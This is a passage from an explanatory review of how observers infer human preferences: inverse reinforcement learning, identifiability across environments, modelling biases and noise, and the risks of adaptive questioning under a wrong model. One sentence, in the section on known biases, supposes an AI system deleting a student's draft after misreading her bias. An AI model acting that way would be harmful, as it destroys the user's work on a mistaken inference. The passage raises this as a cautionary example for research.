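By the third choice, the search has permanently ruled out 0.37. If it continues, it will settle on 0.247, which is what the garden is worth to her only when the fee is about 25p. A system that used this estimate to plan a free afternoon would undervalue the garden by a third. The error would not show up in the data, because her choices are perfectly consistent and the range narrows as fast as before.

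Another woman would make the same choices if the garden were always worth 37p to her but she minded each pound of the fee one and a half times as much as the learner assumes. Her θ is stable, and the learner has the wrong task reward.

The result about constants suggests a way to tell the two women apart. Charging someone 25p to stay and paying her 25p to go home are tasks whose rewards differ only by a constant, so a person with a fixed θ should behave the same in both. The woman who minds money more will go home if she is charged more than 25p to stay or paid more than 25p to leave. The woman whose enjoyment suffers from fees will want at least 37p to leave, because the garden is now free. The students failed a similar test when those who owned a mug asked more for it than others would give up to get one.

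Instead of assuming a fixed reward, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each task its own reward function, drawn from a distribution that all the tasks share. The learner estimates this distribution along with the individual rewards. The centre of the distribution corresponds to the general part of a preference, g, and its width shows how much the task-specific part, s, is likely to change the reward in the next task. The learner cannot predict that reward perfectly, but it can estimate its margin of error. This model is probably more realistic for human participants, because people's learning rates and risk tolerance agree so poorly from task to task.

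### How different the environments must be

Amin and colleagues change a task's reward. An observer can also keep the reward fixed and change how the environment works, for example by moving the bridge. Rolland and colleagues derive an exact test of whether two environments differ enough for an observer to identify a reward that depends on both state and action.

Each environment alone leaves one free number per state. But the reward is the same in both, so the formula for r must give the same value in both, which provides one equation for every combination of state and action. With 18 states and 5 actions, there are 90 equations for 36 unknown numbers. They determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank 35, one less than the number of unknowns. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments of this size 100 times, and the rank was always 35.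 In a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance that a move ended on a random neighbouring square from 20% to 40% was enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Using two demonstrators in the same grid who discounted the future differently was also enough.

Observing a person in more environments can't fully identify her reward function if the state includes something she can't influence in any of them, such as the weather. Disliking rain lowers the value of all her options equally, so it doesn't affect her choices. This is consistent with the result that only a constant remains undetermined, because that result assumes she is observed in every conceivable environment, including ones where she can pay to go somewhere dry.

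Predicting what she will do takes less information than identifying what she wants. Suppose an observer has watched her in two environments, and watching her in a third would reveal nothing more about her reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that any reward function that fits her behaviour in the first two then gives optimal behaviour in the third. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the walker about. No number of wind patterns identified the reward, but four were enough to predict optimal behaviour under any other pattern. The remaining uncertainty about her reward doesn't affect these predictions as long as she can't control the wind.

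Assumptions about the form of the reward can also help identify it when varying the environment isn't enough. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, two environments weren't enough to identify the reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and new investment), they recovered the weights exactly. Such a list is easy to justify for a firm's profits, but if a person cares about something that isn't on the list, the inferred reward won't show it.

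All these results require the observer to know every choice probability and to have the right model of choice noise. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model.

### Letting the learner pick the environment

Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose the square where a walk begins. It ranks the squares by expected information gain, which it estimates by simulating walks under reward functions drawn from its posterior.

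In two kinds of grid, this reduced uncertainty about the rewards faster than choosing starting squares at random, and led to better policies. It also beat an earlier rule that picks the square where the person's actions are hardest to predict. In the grid with a jail, the earlier rule chose the jail every time. Nobody can leave the jail, so all actions there are equally good and the person picks among them at random. Her behaviour there is as unpredictable as possible, but it reveals nothing about her rewards for mud, water or lava. The earlier rule did not separate randomness in her choices from uncertainty about her reward, whereas expected information gain subtracts that randomness.

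Bajgar and colleagues also found that a whole walk was more informative than a single step. In the grid with a separate reward for every square, however, single steps from well-chosen squares were more informative than a walk with the same number of steps. Whether to ask for walks therefore depends on how much effort walks and single steps each require from the demonstrator. A driver, for example, would much rather drive for a few minutes than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots.

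In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) let the learner redesign the environment. For each candidate environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its current beliefs, where regret is the reward lost by not knowing the true reward function. It then selects the environment where this lowest regret is highest for the next demonstration. This avoids wasting demonstrations on uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour in any available environment.

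In one experiment, a maze had three goal squares and several strips of lava, and the learner could add or move walls. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always walked to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. Placing walls at random also failed to reveal all the goals, and sometimes made the maze impossible to solve. When the learner used the regret rule to choose the walls, it found all three goals and nearly all the lava after watching two walks in each of three mazes.

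Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested the method on harder control problems: a continuous maze and three simulated robots, varying the robots' bodies and the strength of gravity. Each method received 50 demonstrations, and the table gives its average score in ten new environments. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the demonstrator.

| | Copying actions in one environment | Reward from one environment | Reward from random environments | Reward from chosen environments |
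|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | −6 | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | −14 | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 130 | 44 | 53 | 69 |

The three reward-learning methods score 37, 51 and 57 on average, so having several environments accounts for more of the improvement than choosing them well. Choosing the environments clearly helped in the maze and probably helped with the swimming robot. For the other two robots, random environments did slightly better, though the differences are within the margin of error. Copying can be the best policy when the same movements work everywhere, as with the swimming robot.

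In the continuous maze, giving the learner more demonstrations in a single environment hardly improved its score, whereas with chosen environments the score rose until it levelled off after about 25 demonstrations.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee of how many demonstrations its method needs, which Kleine Buening and colleagues do not offer for theirs. The learner first cycles through all the available environments, because it can't tell which are informative until it has a rough idea of the reward. It then picks the environment whose optimal behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward it knows least about. After n rounds, the learner's loss in the worst of the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, regardless of how many there are.

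The guarantee also extends to new environments, except for an error that more data from the available environments cannot remove. Villin and colleagues report that the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's noise level is known. If the demonstrator is suboptimal in some other way, the error grows in proportion to that suboptimality.

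A person who knows what she wants can choose the environments herself. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher who knows the reward function and wants to convey it with little feedback. Its algorithm picks environments that rule out different wrong rewards, then picks the feedback to give in each. Robots taught this way did better in new environments than robots whose teachers spread the same amount of feedback evenly. Even unlimited feedback in one environment left the reward ambiguous. The best kind of feedback depended on how much the teacher could give. With only five pieces, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, since each one implies that the path shown beats every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two paths narrowed it down most, because they can also rank paths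 that nobody would demonstrate.

### New targets and new tasks

An experimenter who wants variety still has to decide what to vary. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, examined this choice with a simulated robot arm that performed tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. Like Amin and colleagues, they added a known reward for each task to an unknown reward shared by all tasks, which they called the common-sense reward. In one version, the shared reward encouraged the arm to move at a particular speed. The demonstrators were programs trained on both rewards. They tested whether a new robot, trained from scratch on the learned reward, would move at the right speed.

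When the learner saw only one task with one target, the reward it learned correlated at only 0.18 with the true one. A new robot trained on that reward failed to reach the right speed even in the same task. Unidentifiability can't explain this failure, because any reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal should at least reproduce that behaviour in the task where it was demonstrated. Glazer and colleagues trace the problem to the training method, which adjusts the reward and the robot together without testing whether the finished reward can train a robot by itself.

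Next, they varied the target within one task, for example by moving the drawer. New robots then reached 82 to 93% of the right speed on new targets in the same task, but only 20 to 50% in other tasks. A robot trained without any common-sense reward reached 40% in a later test on a different task, so what the learner picked up from one task was probably useless in the others. The reward carried over to a task the learner had never seen only when the demonstrations covered six tasks, with five targets in each. The new robot reached 86% of the right speed on that unseen task, and the learned reward had a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward.

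The contrast is striking because the shared reward was simple and had nothing to do with drawers or buttons. Asking the woman with the $400 about other amounts and delays is like moving the drawer. It will probably improve predictions of her choices about money, but an experimenter who wants an estimate that carries over to other kinds of choices should also ask about food, health or effort. It is less certain how well that would work for her than for the robots, because the researchers built the robots' shared reward to be identical in every task.

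## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

The methods for choosing tasks and environments mostly assume that the person acts optimally or makes errors that scatter around the best action. But people also make mistakes that consistently go in one direction. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes she planned well has to conclude that she wanted to lose sleep and then be late. More likely, she wanted to submit the paper and underestimated the work, but the observer can't establish that from her behaviour alone.

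### A planner and a reward

A planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour. It covers a person's skill as well as her biases, false beliefs and slips:

behaviour = planner(reward)

The observer sees only the behaviour, so both the planner and the reward are hidden. The choice models described so far assume a planner, usually the logistic rule, and infer the reward.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming a planner. Suppose a woman can have tea or coffee every morning and always chooses tea. At least three explanations fit her choices perfectly.

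| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the better option | 1 | 0 |
| Perverse: takes the worse option | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 |

All three predict that she will have tea tomorrow, so predicting her behaviour doesn't require choosing between them. But a system that makes her breakfast has to choose, because it should bring her coffee if her planner is perverse.

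The general argument goes as follows:

1. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
2. This remains true if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. With an optimal demonstrator, varying the task removes most of the ambiguity, but here it need not remove any.
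3. When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward.
4. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the table are hardly longer than that. The perfect planner, for example, only needs a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.
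5. The intended pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify each of her biases. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.
6. Even the intended pair has a twin. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given produces the same behaviour, and the program is barely longer.

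Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of these steps except step 5 for any reasonable programming language. They support step 5 with examples and call it a conjecture. Step 6 doesn't depend on step 5, so we can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

The result shows that inferring preferences requires some assumption about how people act on what they want, and that no amount of observation can supply this assumption. It does not prove that the inference is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They think people already share these assumptions, which is also the view in the essay about Alice the poker player.

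In the logistic rule, changing the sign of both β and every value leaves β(V_later − V_now) the same, so the predicted probabilities don't change either. Experimenters avoid this problem by allowing only positive values of β. This assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't, which few would dispute. The assumption rules out the perverse planner, but the experimenter still can't tell from it whether the student misjudged her workload.

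### What a change of design can settle

Suppose a canteen's ordering app preselects one of two lunches, and customers can switch with a tap. When the app preselects the vegetarian dish, a regular customer orders it on 80% of days. She may like it, or she may tend to accept whatever the app suggests. A simple choice model includes both:

ln( P(vegetarian) / P(meat) ) = t ± b

Here t is her taste for the vegetarian dish and b is the pull of the default. We add b when the app preselects the vegetarian dish and subtract it when the app preselects meat. Her orders so far show only that t + b = 1.39. Watching her for another year would measure this sum more precisely but would not separate t from b.

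The experimenter then moves the default to the meat dish, and she orders the vegetarian one on 35% of days. This gives t − b = −0.62, so t = 0.38 and b = 1.00. The model predicts that she would order the vegetarian dish on 59% of days if the app preselected nothing, and the experimenter can also check this prediction.

b may not reflect a mistake. She might treat the default as a recommendation from the cook, or care too little about lunch to bother tapping. The experimenter can test these explanations by telling her that the app preselects a dish at random, or by requiring a tap for either dish. If the pull disappears, she probably had a reason for following the default. If it persists, most people would call it a bias, though that is a judgement about her rather than a measurement.

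No design can separate her taste for vegetarian food from a taste for meat combined with a perverse planner. Both explanations give the same probability for every order under every default, so the expected information gain about which is right is always zero. Paying her £5 to order meat is informative only if the experimenter already assumes that she wants money, because a perverse person who likes money would refuse the payment, but one who dislikes money would accept it.

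### Writing known biases into the model

Psychologists have documented many biases, so an observer can include the likely ones in the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), using Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting.

Shah and colleagues simulate walkers who discount hyperbolically and pass a small reward on the way to a large one. A naive walker doesn't foresee the temptation and stops at the small reward, while a sophisticated walker foresees it and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An observer who assumed optimal planning would conclude that the naive walker likes the small reward best and that the sophisticated walker dislikes being near it. If the observer's model included hyperbolic discounting, the same reward function would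 be consistent with both walks.

An observer who knows about a person's bias can use it to infer preferences that rational behaviour would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a rational walker keeps away from a hole whichever reward she prefers, so her route doesn't reveal her preference. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, so the observer can tell which one it is.

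Assuming the wrong bias can be as bad as assuming none. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who attributed the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night. An AI system might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

Even modelling the right bias may not be enough to infer what people want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people discount hyperbolically, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. The standard model of patience is hyperbolic, so this result applies to it directly.

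### Learning the bias from several tasks

Instead of guessing which biases a person has, Shah and colleagues tried to learn her planner from data. They represented it as a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and returns a probability for each action. This requires the assumption that she plans in the same way in similar environments. It also needs something to exclude the perverse planner, which fits any number of tasks as well as the true one does. They tried two options:

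- Known rewards: the network first learns the planner from tasks where the observer knows what the person wants, then uses it to infer her reward in other tasks.
- Near-optimality: the network starts by imitating a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

They tested these on 12 simulated demonstrators in mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Six demonstrators had no choice noise: one each was optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. The other six were the same types with logistic choice noise. The score is the reward a system would collect by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows their average results for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

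| How the observer models the planner | Without choice noise | With choice noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 75 | 85 |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 |
| Network learned with no starting assumption | 3 | 3 |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimality | 96 | 48 |

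For demonstrators without choice noise, learning the planner was no better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often reaches the best square eventually, and the observer only needs to know which square that is to do well in these mazes. Most of the benefit of learning therefore came from not having to know in advance how noisy the demonstrator was. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the network with known rewards scored about 99, compared with about 76 for the one that assumed noisy rationality.

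Shah and colleagues conclude that a neural network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation scored 96, but with noise its score fell to 48, well below both networks that learned the planner successfully.

The network with no starting assumption shows that the ambiguity matters in practice. It recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls moved better than any other method, getting 72% of them correct. An estimate can therefore predict behaviour in new environments and still be useless for acting on someone's behalf.

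The method also needed 8,000 demonstrations, each giving a complete policy, which no person could provide. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a constant planner is a strong assumption too, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Even people's learning rates changed greatly between the butterfly, box and key games.

### A noise level for each kind of feedback

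A simpler approach is to keep the logistic rule but measure β instead of guessing it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) argues that each kind of feedback needs its own β. For example, comparing two routes is easier than steering a robot along one, so people probably make fewer mistakes when comparing.

The experimenter first estimates β in a calibration phase, by telling people which reward to pursue, collecting their feedback, and finding the β that makes that feedback most probable. The experimenter then uses the same kind of feedback to infer an unknown reward. In simulations with 20 calibration responses, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true β.

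Overestimating β, which means assuming people are more rational than they are, does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a woman values option A £20 more than option B. An observer knows that she values one option £20 more than the other, but thinks it equally likely that she prefers A or B.

| Assumed β per pound | Probability given to the truth if she picks A | If she picks B by mistake |
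|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

An observer who assumes too low a β learns slowly from good choices, while one who assumes too high a β treats a mistake as near proof of the opposite preference. If her true β is 0.01, she has about a one-in-four chance of picking B more often than A in 20 choices. An observer who assumed a β of 0.1 would then be at least 98% sure of the wrong answer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a low β when it can't be calibrated.

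Calibration can also compensate for some biases that the logistic rule doesn't describe. It improved the estimates for short-sighted people and for people who focus on the most intense moments of an experience. It didn't help with optimism. The best β for optimistic people varied more from one reward function to another, so a β measured on a known reward poorly predicted the best β for an unknown one.

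The noise level also affects which question to ask. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons for people with a high β, but comparisons were more informative for people with a low β, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. Demonstrations usually seem more informative because the person chooses from every possible route. But a very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random, and many routes reveal little about the reward, so it can help to use a comparison that leaves those routes out.

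Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Calibration worked better than the default of β = 1 for demonstrations, was no worse for comparisons, and helped most when the program could choose between the two. The sample was tiny, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Calibration may be harder outside a laboratory, because it requires people to pursue a reward that isn't their own as if it were.

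The same reasoning applies to other kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds, including ratings and corrections, as choices from different sets of options.

Noise can vary even within one demonstration if a person attends to some things and not others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of a task. The robot asks the person to demonstrate again while attending to features she seemed to neglect, then assumes a high β for those features and a low one for the rest. This lets it treat her earlier neglect as inattention instead of indifference. However, Slovic's work on constructed preferences suggests that drawing attention to a feature may make people give it more weight than they otherwise would.

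### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can teach a system, it can choose the teacher as well as the question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that each teacher's β is known in advance, and the system chooses a pair of items and a teacher at every step. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also allow for differences in teachers' expertise and cost, and let the system decide when asking is worthwhile. Their method did better than baselines without active teacher selection.

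A less rational teacher can be more informative than a perfectly rational one. Suppose the system knows that A is better than B, but not whether by 1 point or by 5. A perfect teacher picks A in both cases, so her answer provides no information about the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 92% of the time if it is 5, so her answer provides 0.10 bits.

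Choosing among teachers this way is reasonable if they want the same thing and differ only in how well they express it. But if they want different things, a system that attributes their disagreements to a low β will treat some people's preferences as errors.

### How much error a model can contain

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works this out for an observer with unlimited data from one environment.

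| Error in the observer's model | What the observer can still infer |
|---|---|
| The wrong β in the logistic rule | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The wrong kind of noise, but the best action is still the most probable | The correct optimal policy |
| Assuming optimal behaviour when she errs | Nothing guaranteed |
| A wrong discount factor, or a wrong view of how she thinks the environment works | Nothing guaranteed, however small the error |

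The first row is compatible with the warning by Ghosal and colleagues about overestimating β, because the effect of a wrong β depends on how much data the observer has. With unlimited data, the observer knows exactly how often she takes each action, and a wrong β only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. The observer can't average out her slips from just five responses, so a β that is too high gives them too much weight.

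The second row doesn't cover the canteen customer. She slightly prefers the vegetarian dish but usually orders meat when the app preselects it. An observer who used the logistic rule without a term for the default would wrongly infer that she prefers meat.

A small error in the discount factor can matter when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose a woman gains 1,000 points from a party and loses 1,010 to a hangover the next morning. If her discount factor is 0.98 per day, the party is worth about 10 points to her overall, so she goes. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.99 calculates that she should barely care, and has to explain her enthusiasm by a greater love of parties or a milder hangover. This mistake grows with the size of the two rewards. Capping rewards at about 100 would reduce the discrepancy to about one point, though Skalse and Abate say that assumptions about the true reward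 leave their analysis largely unchanged.

They also prove that a slight change in a person's action probabilities can completely change the reward estimate, but the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

All these results describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. The overconfident and underconfident walkers in Shah's mazes were wrong about how the environment works, because they misjudged the chance of slipping. The exact calculation did not account for this error, yet it still recovered 98% and 99% of the available reward when the walkers' choices had no added noise. But a simple maze with a few rewarding squares offers far fewer ways to go wrong than arranging someone's finances or medical care.

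Researchers have recently looked for weaker assumptions that still allow useful conclusions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well. They assume either that her average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, or that her behaviour approaches the logistic rule over time. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her reward and show that no guarantees are possible for others.

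*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a limit on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best possible result, instead of modelling the noise in their choices. Suppose walkers lose 1 point on each ordinary square, and one walker takes a detour of eight such squares to avoid two squares of mud. If her route is never more than 2 points worse than the best one, she must lose at least 3 points on each square of mud. A clumsier walker, whose route may be up to 10 points worse than the best one, crosses two squares of mud to avoid a detour of 20 ordinary squares. If both dislike mud equally, they lose at most 15 points on each square of it. The observer gets a range of 3 to 15 points instead of a single estimate, and can rely on it only if the assumed limits of 2 and 10 are right.

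## When adaptive questioning makes a wrong model worse

A wrong choice model can mislead an experimenter whatever questions they ask, but an adaptive method also uses that model to choose the questions. It picks questions that would be informative if the model were right, and these often cover only a small part of the range the experimenter cares about. The fitted model then predicts well in that part and may predict badly elsewhere.

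### A straight line through a curve

Suppose an experimenter asks a woman the most rent she would pay for the same flat at different distances from her office. Her limit is £1,000 a month next door, £900 at 5 km and £600 at 10 km, because each extra kilometre bothers her more than the one before. Her limit at x kilometres is 1,000 − 4x² pounds, and her answers scatter around this figure. The experimenter's model wrongly assumes that her limit falls in a straight line as distance increases, with the same amount of scatter at every distance.

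If the true relationship were a straight line, the most informative plan would be to ask half the questions about 0 km and half about 10 km, because widely separated points give the most precise estimate of the slope. The table compares the line fitted under this plan with the line fitted using evenly spread questions, after enough answers for the scatter to average out. The typical error is the root mean square error over the whole range.

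| Distance | Her true limit | Line from the two extremes | Line from evenly spread questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,067 |
| 2.5 km | £975 | £900 | £967 |
| 5 km | £900 | £800 | £867 |
| 7.5 km | £775 | £700 | £767 |
| 10 km | £600 | £600 | £667 |
| Typical error | | £73 | £30 |

The line fitted to the extremes is correct at both ends but £100 too low in the middle. More questions at the ends wouldn't help, because the line already goes through the right values there. The model's margin of error wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it is narrowest at 5 km, where the prediction is furthest from the truth. It is narrowest there because the prediction draws equally on the answers from both ends.

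### Active learning bias

Active learning is the machine-learning term for letting a program choose its own data. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied how much this choice can harm predictions when the model is wrong. They define the bias as

bias = (error on new cases after adaptive questioning) / (lowest error the model can reach) − 1

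In the rent example, the evenly spread questions produce the best possible line. The line from the extremes has six times the squared error, so the bias in squared error is 5.

Their first simulations resemble this example. The true responses followed a quadratic curve. In each of 1,000 simulated experiments, the program asked 100 questions, chosen either adaptively or at random from the range the researchers later used for testing. When the model was a quadratic or a cubic, both of which can reproduce the curve, adaptive questions reduced the error faster than random ones, but both methods reached the same final accuracy. When the model was a straight line, adaptive questioning ended with a larger error than random questioning.

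Sloman and colleagues varied how wrong the model was by drawing curves with different coefficients. For each curve, they measured how far the true distribution of responses was from the predictions of the best-fitting line. The larger this distance, the larger the bias, and the same was true when they fitted a quadratic to cubic curves.

For models of this kind with a fixed amount of noise, the answers don't affect which question is most informative, so the program chose the same lopsided set of questions whatever the true curve was. Those questions did more harm when the model fitted the curve less well. They had expected a worse model to pick worse questions, but that can't explain this result.

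The researchers found a similar pattern in simulated choices about risk. A participant could accept a gamble, winning G with probability p and otherwise losing L, or refuse it and keep what she had. The model was a simple version of expected utility theory, with one parameter, α, between 0 and 1:

V = p G^α − (1 − p) L^α

The simulated participants followed prospect theory rather than expected utility theory, so they weighted probabilities unevenly and counted losses up to twice as heavily as gains. After 100 questions from a pool of 200 gambles, the adaptive method predicted choices across the whole pool worse than random questioning did. Sloman and colleagues say such drops in accuracy can be severe. When the participants followed expected utility theory, the adaptive method learned faster than random questioning and did no worse in the end.

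The choice of gambles can determine the estimate. For example, suppose a woman values money in proportion to the amount but counts losses double, and her choices follow the logistic rule with β = 1.

| | 40% chance to win £30, otherwise lose £10 | 60% chance to win £10, otherwise lose £30 |
|---|---|---|
| How often she accepts | 50% | Almost never |
| Estimate of α from this gamble alone | 0.37 | 1 |
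| Resulting prediction for the other gamble | Accepts 50% of the time | Accepts almost always |

Both predictions in the last row are wrong by about 50 percentage points. Expected information gain is the same for both gambles, because for any α the model's value for one is the negative of its value for the other. If the experimenter asked about both equally often, the estimate would be about 0.67, and the model would predict that she accepts the first gamble 75% of the time and the second 25%, so both predictions would be off by 25 points. No value of α fits her, so an experimenter using this model can at best spread the error over the gambles that matter.

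The bias shrank when the model assumed more noise than there really was. In the curve-fitting simulations, raising the assumed standard deviation of the responses from 100 to 1,000 removed it. The bias also disappeared when the noisier model was given the questions that the less noisy model had picked, so the benefit came almost entirely from the wider spread of its predictions rather than from safer questions. The simulations scored each prediction by the probability it gave to the actual response, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Making the assumed standard deviation ten times as large cuts the penalty for a given error to a hundredth.

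This makes assuming more noise a weaker remedy than it seems. With a vague prior, the line fitted to answers at 0 and 10 km predicts £800 at 5 km however much noise the model assumes. Assuming more noise rightly makes the experimenter less sure of that figure but doesn't bring it closer to £900. In a version of the curve problem with yes-or-no responses, assuming more noise reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

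### A misleading prior

A wrong prior is less serious than a wrong model, because the answers can correct the prior as long as it gives the truth some probability. *Knowing what to know* uses simulations to test whether adaptive questioning speeds up or delays this correction.

Adaptive questioning speeds up recovery from a wrong prior when the aim is to estimate parameters. In one set of simulations, a program estimated people's ability from 31 test questions. In some of these simulations, its prior was centred two standard deviations above or below the group's true average. The adaptive test still ended with more probability on a person's true ability than a fixed test with one question at each level of difficulty, even when the fixed test started from the correct prior.

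In simulated memory experiments with 100 questions, adaptive design again beat a fixed design that started from the same prior. But the prior mattered more than the design here, and a fixed design with the correct prior beat an adaptive one with a misleading prior. After 100 questions, a prior that treated all parameter values as equally likely did nearly as well as the correct one. In a much shorter experiment, the correct prior would keep more of its early advantage.

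Adaptive questioning can make things worse when the aim is to choose between models. Each model's predictions depend on the prior for its parameters, so a wrong prior can make the true model predict badly. Suppose a person's memory fades exponentially and she has a 30% chance of recalling a word after a minute. The experimenter's prior for the exponential model assumes much faster forgetting, so that model gives a 0.25% chance of recall. The rival power-law model, with its own prior, gives 44%. If she recalls the word, the odds shift by a factor of more than 170 towards the wrong model. An adaptive method designed to separate the models will favour delays like this one, because the models' predictions differ so much there.

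In the simulations that compared these two models, one misleading prior led the program to favour the wrong model for at least 80 questions, and adaptive selection made the error worse. That prior looks cautious because it spreads the predictions over as wide a variety of forgetting curves as possible. The program recovered faster with the other misleading prior, which treated all parameter values as equally likely, but the design of the simulations doesn't establish that the flat prior was the reason. The same risk exists whenever the experimenter's target doesn't fully specify a person's behaviour, as in a model with nuisance parameters.

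One way to reduce the risk is to estimate the parameters before comparing the models. Cavagnaro and colleagues did this in a 2016 study of discounting, but it took up three-quarters of an 80-question session. Another is to build each participant's prior from the answers of earlier participants, which needs no extra questions but treats people unequally. A third option, scoring questions by how much they reveal about the models and parameters together, helped in one of the two misleading cases and seemed to make the other worse. The experimenter can also simulate the whole experiment, which needs no participants, with populations that differ from the prior and check whether it still picks the right model.

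### Three sources of error on new cases

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide a wrong model's error into parts and derive a rule for choosing questions that should keep it small. Let "best" be the prediction from the parameter values that work best across new cases, and "fitted" the prediction after the experiment. Then

E[(fitted − true)²] = E[(best − true)²] + E[(fitted − best)²] + 2 E[(best − true)(fitted − best)]

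where E averages over new cases. The first term is the error built into the model, which no data can reduce. The second is the estimation error, from having found the wrong parameter values. The third measures error amplification. It is positive if the other two errors tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel.

Suppose the true limit for one flat is £900 and the best version of a model predicts £910. Two fitted models predict £915 and £905, each £5 from the best version. Their squared errors are 100 + 25 + 100 = 225 and 100 + 25 − 100 = 25, respectively.

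For a straight line, the third term, amplification, always averages to zero. In the rent example, the line from the extremes has a squared error of 5,333. Even the best straight line would have an error of 889, and the remaining 4,444 comes from putting the line in the wrong place. Amplification can matter for models that aren't linear in their parameters, which include most choice models.

Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error. The limit is proportional to the largest ratio of a question's share of the new cases to its share of the experiment. If one kind of question makes up 20% of the new cases but only 2% of the experiment, the limit is at least ten times what it would be for a representative experiment, other things being equal.

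Their selection rule multiplies three factors:

score = expected information gain × representativeness × disagreement

- Representativeness is 1 − λ(distance after / distance before). The distance measures how much the questions asked so far differ from the new cases, before and after adding the candidate question. The experimenter sets λ, and a higher value gives this factor more weight.
- Disagreement should pick out questions where the built-in error and the estimation error go in the same direction, since better data there would remove an error that adds to the other. Nobody can compute this without knowing the truth. The program therefore trains a second model that fits the answers so far but disagrees with the first, and it favours questions on which their predictions differ by more than a threshold, τ.

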